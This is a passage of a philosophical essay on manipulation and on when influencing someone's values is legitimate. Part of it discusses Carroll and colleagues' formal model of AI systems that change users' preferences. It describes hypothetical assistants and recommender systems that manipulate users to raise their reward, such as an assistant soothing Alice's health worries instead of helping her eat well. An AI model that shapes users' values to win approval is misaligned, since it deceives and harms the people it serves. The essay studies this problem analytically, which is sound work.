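A defender of the criterion could also appeal to hypothetical consent and condemn only influence that an autonomous person would refuse. But in 2005 the philosopher Sarah Buss argued that autonomous people would accept quite a lot of manipulation and deception. Her best-known example is courtship, which is helped along by "feigned indifference, walks in the moonlight, carefully chosen music, carefully chosen poetry" (quoted in Tillman 2025, *Love and Other Emotions Across Time*). A suitor who explained each of these while doing it would probably fail. Buss thinks that most mutual love depends on some such artifice, and that reasonable people would accept the artifice in order to have love. She concludes that when manipulation is wrong, its wrongness has relatively little to do with autonomy.

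She also argues that people who are manipulated still make their own choices. In the version of this argument about deception that Martin and Strudler set out, people act autonomously if they make the choice they see as justified in the circumstances. Deception doesn't prevent this, so it doesn't undermine their autonomy.

Martin and Strudler reject the first step, using a story by Kierkegaard that Buss also discusses. Johannes makes Cordelia fall in love with him by deceiving her about his feelings and plans, and then abandons her. Cordelia thought she was choosing freely, but Martin and Strudler argue that the more deeply someone is mistaken about the facts, the less their choice expresses what they want, unless the mistake is their own fault or part of a reasonable gamble. In their view, Cordelia's mistake was not part of such a gamble, because she was gambling on love and Johannes was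 not offering it. She had also come to trust him, which put her decision partly under his control.

This seems right about Cordelia, who can say she would have chosen differently if she had known. It may not help when someone has tampered with a person's values. In another of Martin and Strudler's cases, a neuroscientist who hates dogs secretly implants desires in her dog-loving husband, so that he wholeheartedly gives his schnauzer to the pound. They find it hard to say whether he would choose differently once he knew, because he has no other set of values to choose by. They think he ought to feel confused about which choice is really his.

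In a different reply to Buss, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the manipulation autonomous people would accept isn't the wrongful kind. This is plausible, but it requires an account of which kind they would accept. Tillman suggests that seduction can be ethical when it works on desires the other person already has, by strengthening feelings they are out of touch with or easing inhibitions that keep them from what they freely want. This fits a shy man whose date coaxes him onto the dance floor. It is risky as a rule for changing values, because a recruiter can easily describe a newcomer's doubts as inhibitions.

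*Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* agrees with Buss that ordinary seduction is mostly harmless, but makes an exception for a scene in Neil Strauss's book about pickup artists. Ross Jeffries gets a waitress to remember past feelings of attraction, associates those feelings with gestures and objects, and then uses the gestures and objects to attach the feelings to himself. It is doubtful that this works, but if it did, her new desire would not be a response to anything she believed about him, whereas a woman who falls for a man's poetry at least thinks he has good taste. Many people who would tolerate feigned indifference would object to what Jeffries did.

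What people would accept also depends on their relationship. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan thinks that autonomy is less central to small-scale personal relationships than to some other dealings, though it still limits what people may do in them. People who go on dates expect each other to perform a little. The widower who went to his neighbour's Sunday dinners didn't expect a campaign to convert him, and would probably have stayed at home if he had known. But by the time he finds out, he may love her church and be glad that nobody asked for his consent.

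## Outcomes the person would not endorse

The widower's gladness seems to count in the neighbour's favour. If he wished he had never met her, we would think worse of the Sunday dinners, even if she had done nothing different. Under the fifth criterion, influence on a person's values is manipulative if, and only if, the person would not endorse the values they end up with.

The argument for the endorsement criterion is that someone has to judge whether a new value is an improvement, and the person who must live with it has the best claim to do so. When a student's parents and friends disagree about whether university has improved her values, her own judgment settles the question under this criterion.

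Defining manipulation as influence whose outcome the person would not endorse includes some cases that aren't manipulation and excludes some that are. Suppose a teacher gives his class the best arguments for and against belief in God, and one pupil loses his faith and misses it for the rest of his life. The pupil doesn't endorse the outcome, but nobody manipulated him. A mother who lies to her son about a dead soldier to make him brave does manipulate him, even if he had always wanted to be brave and is glad of it at every age. Endorsement could still be useful evidence, or its absence one ground for complaint among several, but we would have to decide whom to ask and when.

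### Before or after

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health increased that satisfaction more than encouraging good habits did. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

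If the earlier Alice is the judge, the assistant has wronged her. That seems right in her case, but always letting the earlier self judge would stop anyone from outgrowing their values. Before Anna gave up meat, she might have found it ridiculous to care about pigs. A six-year-old boy would reject most of what he will care about at thirty. People who have overcome a prejudice have become people their earlier selves disapproved of, and we don't usually think that whoever helped them change wronged them.

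If the later Alice is the judge, the assistant has done nothing wrong, and neither has Elsa's cult. A clumsy sect leaves its members with doubts, so they may condemn it afterwards, while an expert one gets unanimous approval. (Anyone who looks for regret in people's chats with AI systems has to remember this when they don't find any.)

Carroll and colleagues describe an exchange about when nudges are legitimate. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that the nudge may have changed the standards they judge by, and suggested requiring that they approve of it both before and after. This requirement rules out the cult's influence on Elsa, assuming that she would have refused it at the start, but it also lets Anna's earlier self veto the change in her values.

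Pettigrew softens the veto by distinguishing what a person values now from a wider judgement that also gives some weight to what they value at other times. Anna might not care about pigs today but still think that if she came to care about them, that should count for something. This attitude is reasonable, and many people have it about parenthood. But she presumably wouldn't give the same weight to values that a cult had instilled in her with drugs. To decide how much weight her future values deserve, she has to judge whether the change would be legitimate, which is the question we hoped to answer by asking whether she would approve.

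An influencer has complete control over how the person judges the change afterwards, but much less over how they judge it beforehand. Even so, an influencer who works slowly can ask for approval again at every stage. In one thought experiment, Gandhi takes a series of pills, each of which makes him slightly more willing to kill. He approves of each pill before taking it and would approve of it afterwards too.

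### Learning where a value came from

John Christman's first test was whether a person resisted a desire as it developed. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he put more weight on how the person would react now. Roughly, a value is someone's own if they would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how they came to have it. Feeling alienated means rejecting the value and being unable to fit it into an account of one's life that one could accept, which is stronger than wishing one were a bit different. The person must remain free of this alienation across a range of circumstances, and nothing may distort their reflection.

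The later self still judges the change, but only after learning what a manipulator usually hides. Suppose Finley sees the full record of which jazz videos the recommender system chose and what it was optimizing for. Finley may laugh and go on listening, or may feel that the passion was somebody else's idea. The test also leaves people free to outgrow their values. If Anna changed because of a film about a slaughterhouse, reminding her of the film will probably not make her stop caring about animals.

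Whether the influencer can tamper with the person's own verdict depends on the condition that her reflection isn't distorted. Elsa's cult might tell her on the first day exactly which drugs it uses, and teach her to be grateful for them. She would then know how she came to love jazz and feel no alienation. Christman can reply that the cult has distorted her reflection. That is surely true, but Elsa would deny it, so we need a way to recognise distortion that doesn't rely on her verdict. We could naturally check whether she can still take an objection seriously, but then our judgement of the influence would depend mostly on her ability to reason and rather little on her approval.

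The test can also flag values that were acquired innocently. A man who remembers that he took up opera at nineteen to impress a snobbish girlfriend may be too embarrassed to enjoy it for a year. If the embarrassment passes, Christman can say that it was never real alienation. If it doesn't, his love of opera may no longer be his own in Christman's sense, even though the girlfriend did nothing wrong.

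Christman's question is whether a value is the person's own, not whether the influencer acted wrongly. The widower may find his name on the list of people to be converted and be furious with his neighbour, yet not feel alienated from his new faith. In that case the faith is his own, but she still owes him an apology. Similarly, if Beth, the professor with engineered values, learned about the brainwashing and did not mind, that would be some reason to think her devotion to work is her own, but it would not excuse the dean.

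### Preferences about how one's preferences change

Franklin and colleagues suggest consulting the person's attitudes toward their own preferences instead. They distinguish meta-preferences, which are about what one's preferences are or will be, from preference-change preferences, which are about how one's preferences come about. Someone with racist instincts who wants to be rid of them has a meta-preference. A woman who is happy for novels and friends to change what she cares about, but not advertisements, has a preference-change preference. She might object to the advertisements even if they gave her exactly the values she hopes to have.

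This test of legitimacy has a clear advantage over asking the earlier self what it thinks of the result. The earlier self chooses the methods but not the outcome, so Anna can let films and arguments lead her to conclusions she would now reject. The test also explains why nearly everyone would object to subliminal messages. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that people cannot correctly understand why they have a preference if they were unaware of the process that caused it.

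A clever sect would therefore begin by changing the recruit's ideas about how her preferences should change. It would first teach her that doubt is a form of pride and that people learn what matters by obeying someone who already knows. Once she believes this, everything else the sect does to her fits those ideas. We could ask whether she approves of how the ideas themselves were changed, but the sect can teach her to approve of that too.

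The economist David George proposed an answer to this regress in 2001. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, most changes affect only people's ordinary preferences, and we can still judge how someone is doing as long as their preferences about those preferences don't change in step. This is plausible for a taste for soft drinks, since someone can acquire the taste and still wish they hadn't. It helps little with sects, which work by changing both kinds of preference together.

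Another option is to judge the recruit's new values by the views she held, just before she met the sect, about how her values should change. That protects her, but it again gives the earlier self a veto, though a narrower one. A man whose parents taught him that people should learn what matters only from scripture may later decide that experience counts too. This option would count that as a change he shouldn't have made, because he would be judged by the view he has outgrown.

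It is also hard to find out what people prefer. Many have no settled view about how their values should change until someone asks them, and the question may help to produce their answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people's stated preferences varied with the wording and order of the questions, and with whether they had to choose between options, rate them or price them. An influencer who writes the questions therefore has another chance to influence the person's judgment of the outcome.

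Watching what people do isn't enough to learn what they want. Franklin and colleagues mention a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that, without normative assumptions, nobody can learn from observation both how rational someone is and what they prefer. If Finley watches jazz videos until three in the morning, Finley may want to do this or may be failing to do what Finley wants, and the viewing record is consistent with both.

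### Judges who don't exist

Because an imaginary person can't be brainwashed, many philosophers and economists have asked what someone would want under better conditions than real ones, typically with full information, enough time to reflect and no pressure. Some of these conditions are very demanding. Carroll and colleagues mention Roderick Firth's "ideal observer" of 1952, who had to be omniscient, and Richard Brandt's version, who was fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm, but "otherwise normal". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, proposed in 2004 that AI should aim at what people would want if, among other things, they knew more and thought faster.

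However, we have to construct the imaginary judge from a real person. If we start with Elsa as she is now and give her every fact and a year to think, she may go on loving jazz, because no fact about jazz shows that she shouldn't. If we start with Elsa before the cult, her ideal self may never take an interest in jazz. The two ideal Elsas may disagree just as the real ones do, so we again have to choose between the earlier and the later Elsa. This is one reason for Ammann's worry that a person may have several better-informed versions.

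Someone also has to decide which conditions are ideal. Franklin and colleagues point out that requirements such as calm reflection are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are most emotional, and they may not want these overruled by what they would prefer if they were calm and well informed. A sect leader could exploit this by teaching that people see clearly only after forty days of fasting and chanting. His followers would then accept those conditions as ideal, and he could claim to know what they would endorse under them.

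In 2024, the philosopher Christian Tarsney proposed a more modest standard, with AI-generated content in mind. A statement is manipulative under this standard if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly those in which they have the relevant information and enough time to think it over. Applying the standard doesn't require anyone to be omniscient or to know what an AI system intends. Researchers can approximate the conditions by giving people the missing information and a few days, then checking whether they still want what they chose.

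This is a good test for a choice like buying insurance. If a chatbot talks a customer into a policy and she drops it as soon as she reads the exclusions, the sales pitch was flawed. The test works less well for values, because Tarsney's judge uses whatever values the person has. The student could have all the information and time she needs and still not know how much family loyalty matters compared with equality. Information and time don't protect Gandhi either. He could think for a week before taking each pill, and once he was down to 40% of his original reluctance to kill, he would calmly endorse going down to 39%. A system that changed someone's values gradually might never make a statement that failed the test.

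### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Carroll and colleagues state the problem mathematically, which lets us calculate which actions would be best under each choice of judge. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts step by step. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the step earns a reward. The goal is to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward. The standard model scores every step with one fixed reward function. In a *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process, the person's way of scoring can change, including through the system's actions.

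Formally, such a process is a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states of the world, and A is the set of actions.
- Θ is the set of states of mind that the person could be in.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability that action aₜ leads to a particular new state of the world and a particular new state of mind.
- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the score that the person, when in state of mind θ, gives to a step.

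The model covers changes in moods and beliefs as well as values, because all of these count as states of mind. A person in one state of mind can also score steps that occur when they are in another, just as a sober man can have a view about what his friends should do when he is drunk.

In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing. If it shows him the videos, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is his natural self at the next step, whatever he was before. As his natural self, Bob scores the videos at −100 and inaction at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores the videos at +100 and inaction at −100.

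Suppose Bob starts as his natural self and there are three steps. The total is the sum of three scores, but somebody has to decide whether the formula uses Bob's state of mind (θ) at the start (θ₀), at each step (θₜ), or at the end (θ_H, where H is the number of steps).

| Who scores the steps | Videos every time | Never any videos | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Bob (θ₀) | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | No videos |
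| Bob as he is at each step (θₜ) | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Videos |
| Final Bob (θ_H) | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Videos |

Mixed policies, such as showing the videos once and then stopping, never do better than the recommended one. Final evaluation judges a policy by the values Bob ends up with, so brainwashing him can count as good because he approves of it afterward. It recommends converting him even if there is only one step, because he is already a conspiracy theorist when he looks back on that step.

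Real-time evaluation lets each Bob score only what happens to him, which sounds fairer, but its recommendation depends on how many steps are counted. Over two steps, it leaves him alone, because the videos score −100 + 100 = 0 and inaction scores 20. Adding a third step reverses the recommendation, because Bob dislikes the conversion only at the step when it happens and enjoys the results at every later step. A long enough future therefore outweighs any fixed dislike. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for deterministic cases with two states of mind and an irreversible change between them. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then over a long enough period the best policy under real-time evaluation is to change them.

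If −100 seems too mild a score for becoming a conspiracy theorist, natural Bob could give it −1,000, or whatever it takes to outweigh all the later steps. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could go on like this forever. Adding up their scores makes sense only if 100 points mean the same to both of them, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that.

Initial evaluation gives a good result only because of the values Bob started with. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy under this method is to show him the videos at every step. If he then stopped believing the conspiracy theories, the best policy would be to convert him back, because outcomes are still judged by his initial values. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", in which the system keeps people from outgrowing the values they started with.

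### Five more ways to choose

The paper compares these three objectives with five others:

- *Natural shifts reward* uses the scores Bob would have given at each step if the system had left him alone.
- *Constrained real-time reward* lets Bob score each step as he goes along, but forbids the system to alter how his state of mind would have developed without it.
- *Myopic reward* counts only the next step, as Bob scores it now.
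- *Privileged reward* uses the scores of one state of mind that the designer considers the right one.
- *ParetoUD* allows only policies that no possible Bob considers worse than inaction.

If Bob starts as his natural self, all of these leave him alone except possibly privileged reward, where the result depends on which version of Bob the designer picks. They do less well in other cases.

One of these cases, which the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he did become a poet, he would hate it. Initial evaluation favors making him a poet and keeping him at it, however miserable he gets, because that is what he wanted at the start. Natural shifts reward does too, because he would have gone on wanting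 it without the assistant. Both objectives ignore what he thinks after the system has changed him. This was supposed to remove any reason for changing him, but here both objectives still favor changing him and give his later objections no weight.

Myopic reward fails with clickbait because the system looks only one step ahead. It will choose a misleading headline that pleases a reader immediately, even though the headline makes her trust the site less later. Constrained real-time reward avoids influence, so it is no use for a tutor or a therapist, whose work requires influencing people. Privileged reward works if the designer has picked the right self, but to do that the designer must already have settled which self's values should count.

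Real-time evaluation can also favor influence that a person objects to both before and after it changes her. In another of the paper's examples, a person initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but the system can turn her into someone who scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves prefer inaction by the same margin. Over three steps, inaction throughout scores only 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The second policy is the best under real-time evaluation because her new self gives both actions higher scores.

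Carroll and colleagues think that some existing ways of training AI systems resemble these objectives, though the comparison requires simplifying assumptions. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time is close to the real-time reward objective, because users click on what appeals to them at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is more like the final reward objective, because an answer can influence the rater before they rate it.

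### A veto for every self

ParetoUD is the strictest of the eight. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. Let EU_θ(π) be the total score that the person in state of mind θ would expect from policy π, and let π₀ be the policy of doing nothing. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ in Θ.

Every self the person could become must consider the policy at least as good as inaction. The "Pareto" part then picks, from the policies that pass, one where any change that made it better for one self would make it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues present the requirement as a generalisation of Pettigrew's idea that people should approve of a nudge both before and after it.

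In Bob's case, only inaction passes the test. Natural Bob values inaction at 30 over three steps, and any policy that shows the videos even once at −80 or less. Influenced Bob values the videos at 300 and inaction at −300, but his preference can't override natural Bob's.

Some influence passes the test. Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the system can persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The test therefore permits the system to push Taylor in either direction, but it doesn't determine which.

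An influencer gains nothing by tampering with this set of judges. Turning Bob into an enthusiast for conspiracies adds a vote in favour, but no number of such votes can outweigh natural Bob's veto. None of the earlier repairs has this advantage. However, the selves an influencer could create also have vetoes. Suppose an AI tutor could turn a girl into a fanatic who despises education, although it would never do so. Because the fanatic is one of the selves she could become, the fanatic can veto teaching her to read. A system with more ways of changing people is therefore permitted to do less for them, even if it would never use most of those ways.

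The requirement also treats doing nothing as the baseline, which isn't always easy to define. Researchers measuring how much a recommender system influences people have compared it with showing posts in date order, with random recommendations, and with having no platform at all. For a parent there may be no such baseline. A mother who never tried to influence her son's values would be neglecting him, and he would still pick up values from somewhere.

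Carroll and colleagues concede that the test is too conservative for many purposes. They suggest that if no influence passes it, that may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system. This seems a sensible response to Bob's videos, but it would be an odd response to a school.

### The same numbers in a different story

The paper's most important argument uses the example of Diana, who is lying on the couch, tired. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. She becomes energetic if it nudges her and is tired if it doesn't. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and inaction at +10. When energetic, she scores a nudge at +100 and inaction at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and will resent it.

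Diana's case has the same scores as Bob's, the same number of possible states of mind, and two actions with the same effects. Yet many people will think that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the system should leave Bob alone. If they are right, any rule based only on the scores and how actions change them will get one case wrong, because it gives the same answer in both.

The argument depends on the two cases deserving different answers, which Carroll and colleagues assume only for the sake of argument. They admit that nudging Diana may be paternalistic, and a reader who thinks the trainer should leave her in peace can apply the same rule to both cases. Diana's change also looks more like a change of mood than of values. But the same numbers also fit another story. A teenager's aunt keeps taking him along when she visits lonely patients in hospital. At first he hates being asked. While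 the visits go on, he cares about the patients and wants her to keep asking, even in weeks when he won't feel like going. If she stopped, he would soon go back to not caring. Few people would put the aunt's influence in the same category as that of the conspiracy videos.

Another reply is that the numbers must be wrong, because if becoming a conspiracy theorist really is worse for Bob than getting up is for Diana, an accurate record of their preferences should show it. Carroll and colleagues answer that researchers would have to get the numbers by asking people or watching them, and could easily get the same numbers for both. Bob is as sincere about how much he likes the videos as the energetic Diana is about her nudges.

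The model has an obvious gap, which is that nobody in it can score a change of mind itself. Natural Bob can object to the videos, but he can't separately object to becoming someone who likes them, or to how that happens. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score changes from one reward function to another, which would allow the model to include the preferences that Franklin and colleagues describe. This would distinguish Bob from Diana if he minds how the videos change him and she doesn't mind how the trainer changes her. But a system that can change what people want can presumably change these scores too, and we could then write two new stories to fit the new scores.

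In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran extend the model differently. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values, and treat alignment as the problem of regulating how AI systems influence all of them over time. The layers would help to distinguish Diana's tiredness from a change in what she cares about. Like Carroll and colleagues, Kanwal and Tran treat the aim of alignment as underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences count. They want people to endorse the changes on reflection, but they also want people's values to remain coherent and well informed, and they list protection against manipulation separately.

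They are right to list manipulation separately, since Bob, once influenced, might endorse his new outlook even after a good deal of reflection. But their framework then needs an account of manipulation from elsewhere. In Bob's case, the scores leave out mainly how the videos influenced him. The videos may have deceived or frightened him, or kept him watching until he no longer talked to anyone who disagreed. The aunt, by contrast, told her nephew where they were going and let him see the patients for himself.

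## Judging the influencer, several features together, or no definition

None of the five criteria works as a definition on its own, so some philosophers try to define manipulation by the influencer's attitude. The aunt who takes her nephew to the hospital wants him to see for himself why the patients deserve his time, while a company that shows Bob conspiracy videos may not care why he watches, as long as he does. Other philosophers combine several features, and a few think we can manage without a definition.

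### Manipulativeness as a vice

In 2003 Marcia Baron described manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense, an extreme of something people should do in moderation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that manipulative people try to influence others too much, or influence the wrong people, in the wrong way, at the wrong time or for the wrong ends. People at the opposite extreme hold back when they should speak up, such as someone who lets a drunk friend drive home. This view fits influence on values well, because a father can fail his children by never telling them what he cares about or by telling them constantly.

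Baron's idea covers both Iago's hints and Hansel's sulking, since both men go wrong in how they try to get their way. But a mugger also goes wrong in how he influences people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that Baron's remarks distinguish manipulation from coercion. She may have described the character of people who manipulate without saying what manipulation is.

### Not caring about reasons

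In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation is negligent influence. On his view, manipulators choose a method because it works and don't care whether it reveals reasons to the target. A method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to recognise the reasons they have and act on them. Arguments can do this, and so can pictures and displays of emotion. Iago planned carefully, but in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) still calls him negligent because he didn't care whether Othello saw his own real reasons.

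To apply the account, we ask what the influencer would have done if the method had revealed no reasons. A persuader would have chosen another method, while a manipulator might have gone ahead. Klenk counts it as manipulation when a politician gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment only because she wants their votes. By contrast, he thinks a marketer can put up a poster about a new drug's real benefits without manipulating anyone, even if the marketer doesn't care about viewers' aims. But if the marketer would have put up any poster that sold the drug, he is in the same position as the politician.

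Klenk adds a second condition, that the method must really reveal reasons. He introduces it with the example of Mr Spock, whom we can influence only by written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so anyone influencing him would meet the first condition, even someone with a nefarious purpose. The second condition doesn't seem to help here, because the proofs meet it too. It matters more when influencers are wrong about what their methods reveal.

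### A zealot and a careless friend

Suppose Ruth sincerely believes that her colleague will go to hell unless he joins her church. She describes hell to him at lunch every week and cries when he laughs. On Noggle's 1996 account, she isn't manipulating him, because she is moving him towards what she thinks is ideal. On Baron's account, she is probably manipulative, especially if he has asked her to stop.

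On Klenk's account, whether Ruth manipulates her colleague depends on why she cries. If she would have used tears whether or not they showed him anything, she is careless about his reasons, even if she sincerely believes in hell. This is an improvement on Noggle's account, since many sincere recruiters are careless in this way. But perhaps she describes hell only because she thinks it will help her colleague see the danger he is in. She then meets the first condition. Whether she meets the second depends on whether hell exists, because if it doesn't, her descriptions reveal no reason to join. It would be odd if a charge of manipulation depended on a question in theology. If we drop the second condition, this version of Ruth isn't a manipulator. That seems acceptable, although her colleague may still be right to avoid eating with her.

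Suppose Colin loves climbing and wants a partner, and he talks about it constantly to his friend Nora. Everything he says is true, but he never asks himself whether any of it gives her a reason to climb, and he would talk the same way if it didn't. A year later Nora loves climbing too. By Klenk's first test, Colin has manipulated her. That seems harsh, because Nora could and did check what he said by going climbing.

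Klenk can accept the result, since he thinks lovers, parents and bantering friends can manipulate one another. In his view, manipulation is wrong only where the situation calls for persuasion. But then Nora has no complaint, even though Colin manipulated her, and we need another way to tell which careless influences people can complain about. Baron's account seems to give a better answer, which is that Colin isn't manipulative unless he keeps going after Nora has had enough. People will disagree about when that is, but friends usually have some idea.

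An influencer's carelessness about reasons matters more when the target can't check the influencer's claims. If Colin had recruited Nora to a sect whose benefits only members could see, she would have depended on him to care whether his enthusiasm was a good guide to those benefits.

### Does a manipulator have to mean it?

Klenk's account allows people to manipulate without planning to, and Baron also thinks this is possible. In a 2014 paper, she argued that it is enough to aim to get other people to do what one wants while being reckless about how, and that manipulators need not know they are manipulating.

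In an example from the philosopher Kate Manne, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who, in her opinion, don't pay her enough attention. It seems plausible that the presents are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, even though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Manne suggests that people can even behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

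Baron and Manne are probably right that manipulators don't need a conscious plan. Someone who disagrees can deny that Joan manipulates her relatives, but they would also have to deny that small children can be manipulative, since small children may be too young to have complicated intentions about other people's minds. That would be strange, because parents often call them manipulative.

Values complicate this, because people often change someone's values while trying to get something else. Suppose that after ten years of presents, Joan's niece has come to believe that a good person always puts family first. Joan only wanted visits and did not intend to change her niece's values, just as the drill sergeants did not intend to make the young soldier despise civilians. But the soldier had agreed to the sergeants' methods, whereas Joan's presents were already manipulative. The niece can say that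 Joan manipulated her into visiting and that her values changed as a result.

If the recommender system in Finley's case has no intentions, it is unclear who, if anyone, manipulated Finley. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible answers. Manipulation may not require intention, or systems like this may only do something that resembles manipulation. A third possibility is that such a system is manipulative when its designers didn't take enough care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways.

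Klenk asks instead what it is to *be* manipulated. He imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago turns out to be a cyborg, and says that whatever was wrong with Othello's state of mind would still be wrong. This seems right, so Finley may have a complaint even if the system intended nothing. The designers' intentions would still affect how much we blame them.

### Trickery, pressure and clusters

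Several philosophers have followed Rudinow in defining manipulation with an "or", usually as trickery or pressure. This covers far more cases than either does alone, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it doesn't explain why we use one word for two such different things. (Noggle's Mistake Account is an attempt to explain that.)

Patricia Greenspan comes closer to requiring two features together. In 2003 she wrote that cases of manipulation seem to "have a foot in" both coercion and deception without fitting squarely into either. A sect that lies about its meetings and threatens to shun anyone who leaves fits her description. However, boys who push a friend to smoke may tell him nothing false, and someone can misdirect a person without pressuring them.

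In 1995 Felicia Ackerman rejected both kinds of definition. She connected manipulation with several features, including deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses and inhibiting rational deliberation, but argued that none of them is necessary or sufficient for it.

Shlomo Cohen has developed this idea furthest. He argues that "manipulation" is a cluster concept. Its cases share a family resemblance, and the more of the relevant features an influence has, the closer it is to a typical case. One of his ten features is getting into the target's head. A case of Rudinow's illustrates why this shouldn't be a requirement. A man fools a police officer into thinking he is suicidal, and the officer takes him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but her hospital's rules force her to admit him. He seems to have manipulated her too, although he gave her no false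 belief.

The neighbour who invited a lonely widower to dinner every Sunday shows how manipulation might be judged by degree. The table compares her with a neighbour who tells him at the first dinner that she hopes he will join her church, and that he is welcome to come and eat either way. Each of Cohen's ten features scores 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. The scores are only rough judgements for illustration.

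| Cohen's feature | She hides her aim | She tells him her aim |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of intention | 1: she wants to convert him, by company more than by argument | 0: she wants him to make up his own mind |
| Intensity of intention | 2: she means to go on until he joins | 1: she hopes he will join but can accept it if he doesn't |
| Getting into the target's head | 1: she has worked out what he misses | 1: the same |
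| Exploiting psychological vulnerability | 2: she relies on his loneliness | 1: he is lonely, but the dinners don't depend on the church |
| Bypassing or subverting rational control | 1: his affection for her makes him less critical | 1: the same |
| Lack of transparency | 2: he doesn't know about the list | 0: he knows what she hopes for |
| Effect on the target | 0: he is glad | 0: he is glad |
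| Influence for the influencer's sake | 1: she wants to save him and also to please her church | 1: the same |
| Making the target a pawn in a grand plan | 1: he is one name among many | 1: the same |
| Low expectation of influence | 2: he doesn't expect a campaign at dinner | 0: he expects her to try |
| **Total out of 20** | **13** | **6** |

The secretive neighbour is much closer to a typical manipulator than the open one, but no particular total marks the point where manipulation begins.

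The totals are less precise than they look. About four of the secretive neighbour's points come from the same fact, that the widower is lonely and she knows it. It is also unclear how much weight each feature should have. Someone who thinks his present happiness matters most will hardly object to her, while someone who suspects she taught him to feel that way will give his happiness no weight.

Cohen himself relies on perception instead of adding up points. *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (Cohen, 2025) argues that argument and other kinds of influence are usually mixed together. As features of the mixture gradually change, at some point we start to see the influencer as operating the other person like a machine. Cohen calls this "mechanification", and it describes well what the widower might feel when he finds the list. But his daughter may think the congregation operated him like a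 machine, while its members think they were being hospitable. If perception decides, it is hard to say who is wrong. Comparing the features one by one at least helps them find out what they disagree about.

Cohen also argues, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, that manipulation isn't always pro tanto wrong, because no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case. The conclusion doesn't follow from this premise alone, since every case could be wrong because of one feature or another. Similarly, all the patients on a ward may be ill even if no single illness affects them all.

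Cohen's examples of harmless manipulation are more convincing. They include easing someone's insecurities so that they can enjoy company and, in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, some forms of play and politeness. If we use the word as broadly as he does, he is right that some manipulation wrongs nobody, though many people wouldn't call these examples manipulation.

### Which right does it infringe?

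Sophie Gibert argues in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023) that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some independent right. A dealer who lies about a car's brakes, for example, may infringe the buyer's right not to be cheated out of his money, and we can see this without defining manipulation. By her account, most philosophers think they can say what makes manipulation wrong without mentioning any other wrong.

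The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two challenges to Gibert's view. She has to show that every clear case of wrongful manipulation infringes a right, and we must have independent reasons to believe in these rights. If she had to invent a right not to be manipulated for cases that no other right covers, her view would explain nothing.

Massimo Renzo, a critic of Gibert's view, thinks manipulation does have a wrong of its own, because it puts people's capacity to reason to someone else's use, even when the manipulator means well. If Irving manipulates Tonya into staying away from her abusive partner, he promotes an end she has chosen, but he doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Gibert could reply that people have a right to decide such things for themselves, and that Irving infringes it. The dispute would then be partly about whether this right is independent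 of the wrong Renzo describes.

Some wrongful influence on values infringes familiar rights. When Elsa's cult uses drugs on her, it may infringe her right to decide what goes into her body. Beth's case is harder to explain this way, because the psychologists might have changed her values without harming her body or taking anything she owned. Renzo's account doesn't obviously help either, since the psychologists replaced her values without using her reasoning.

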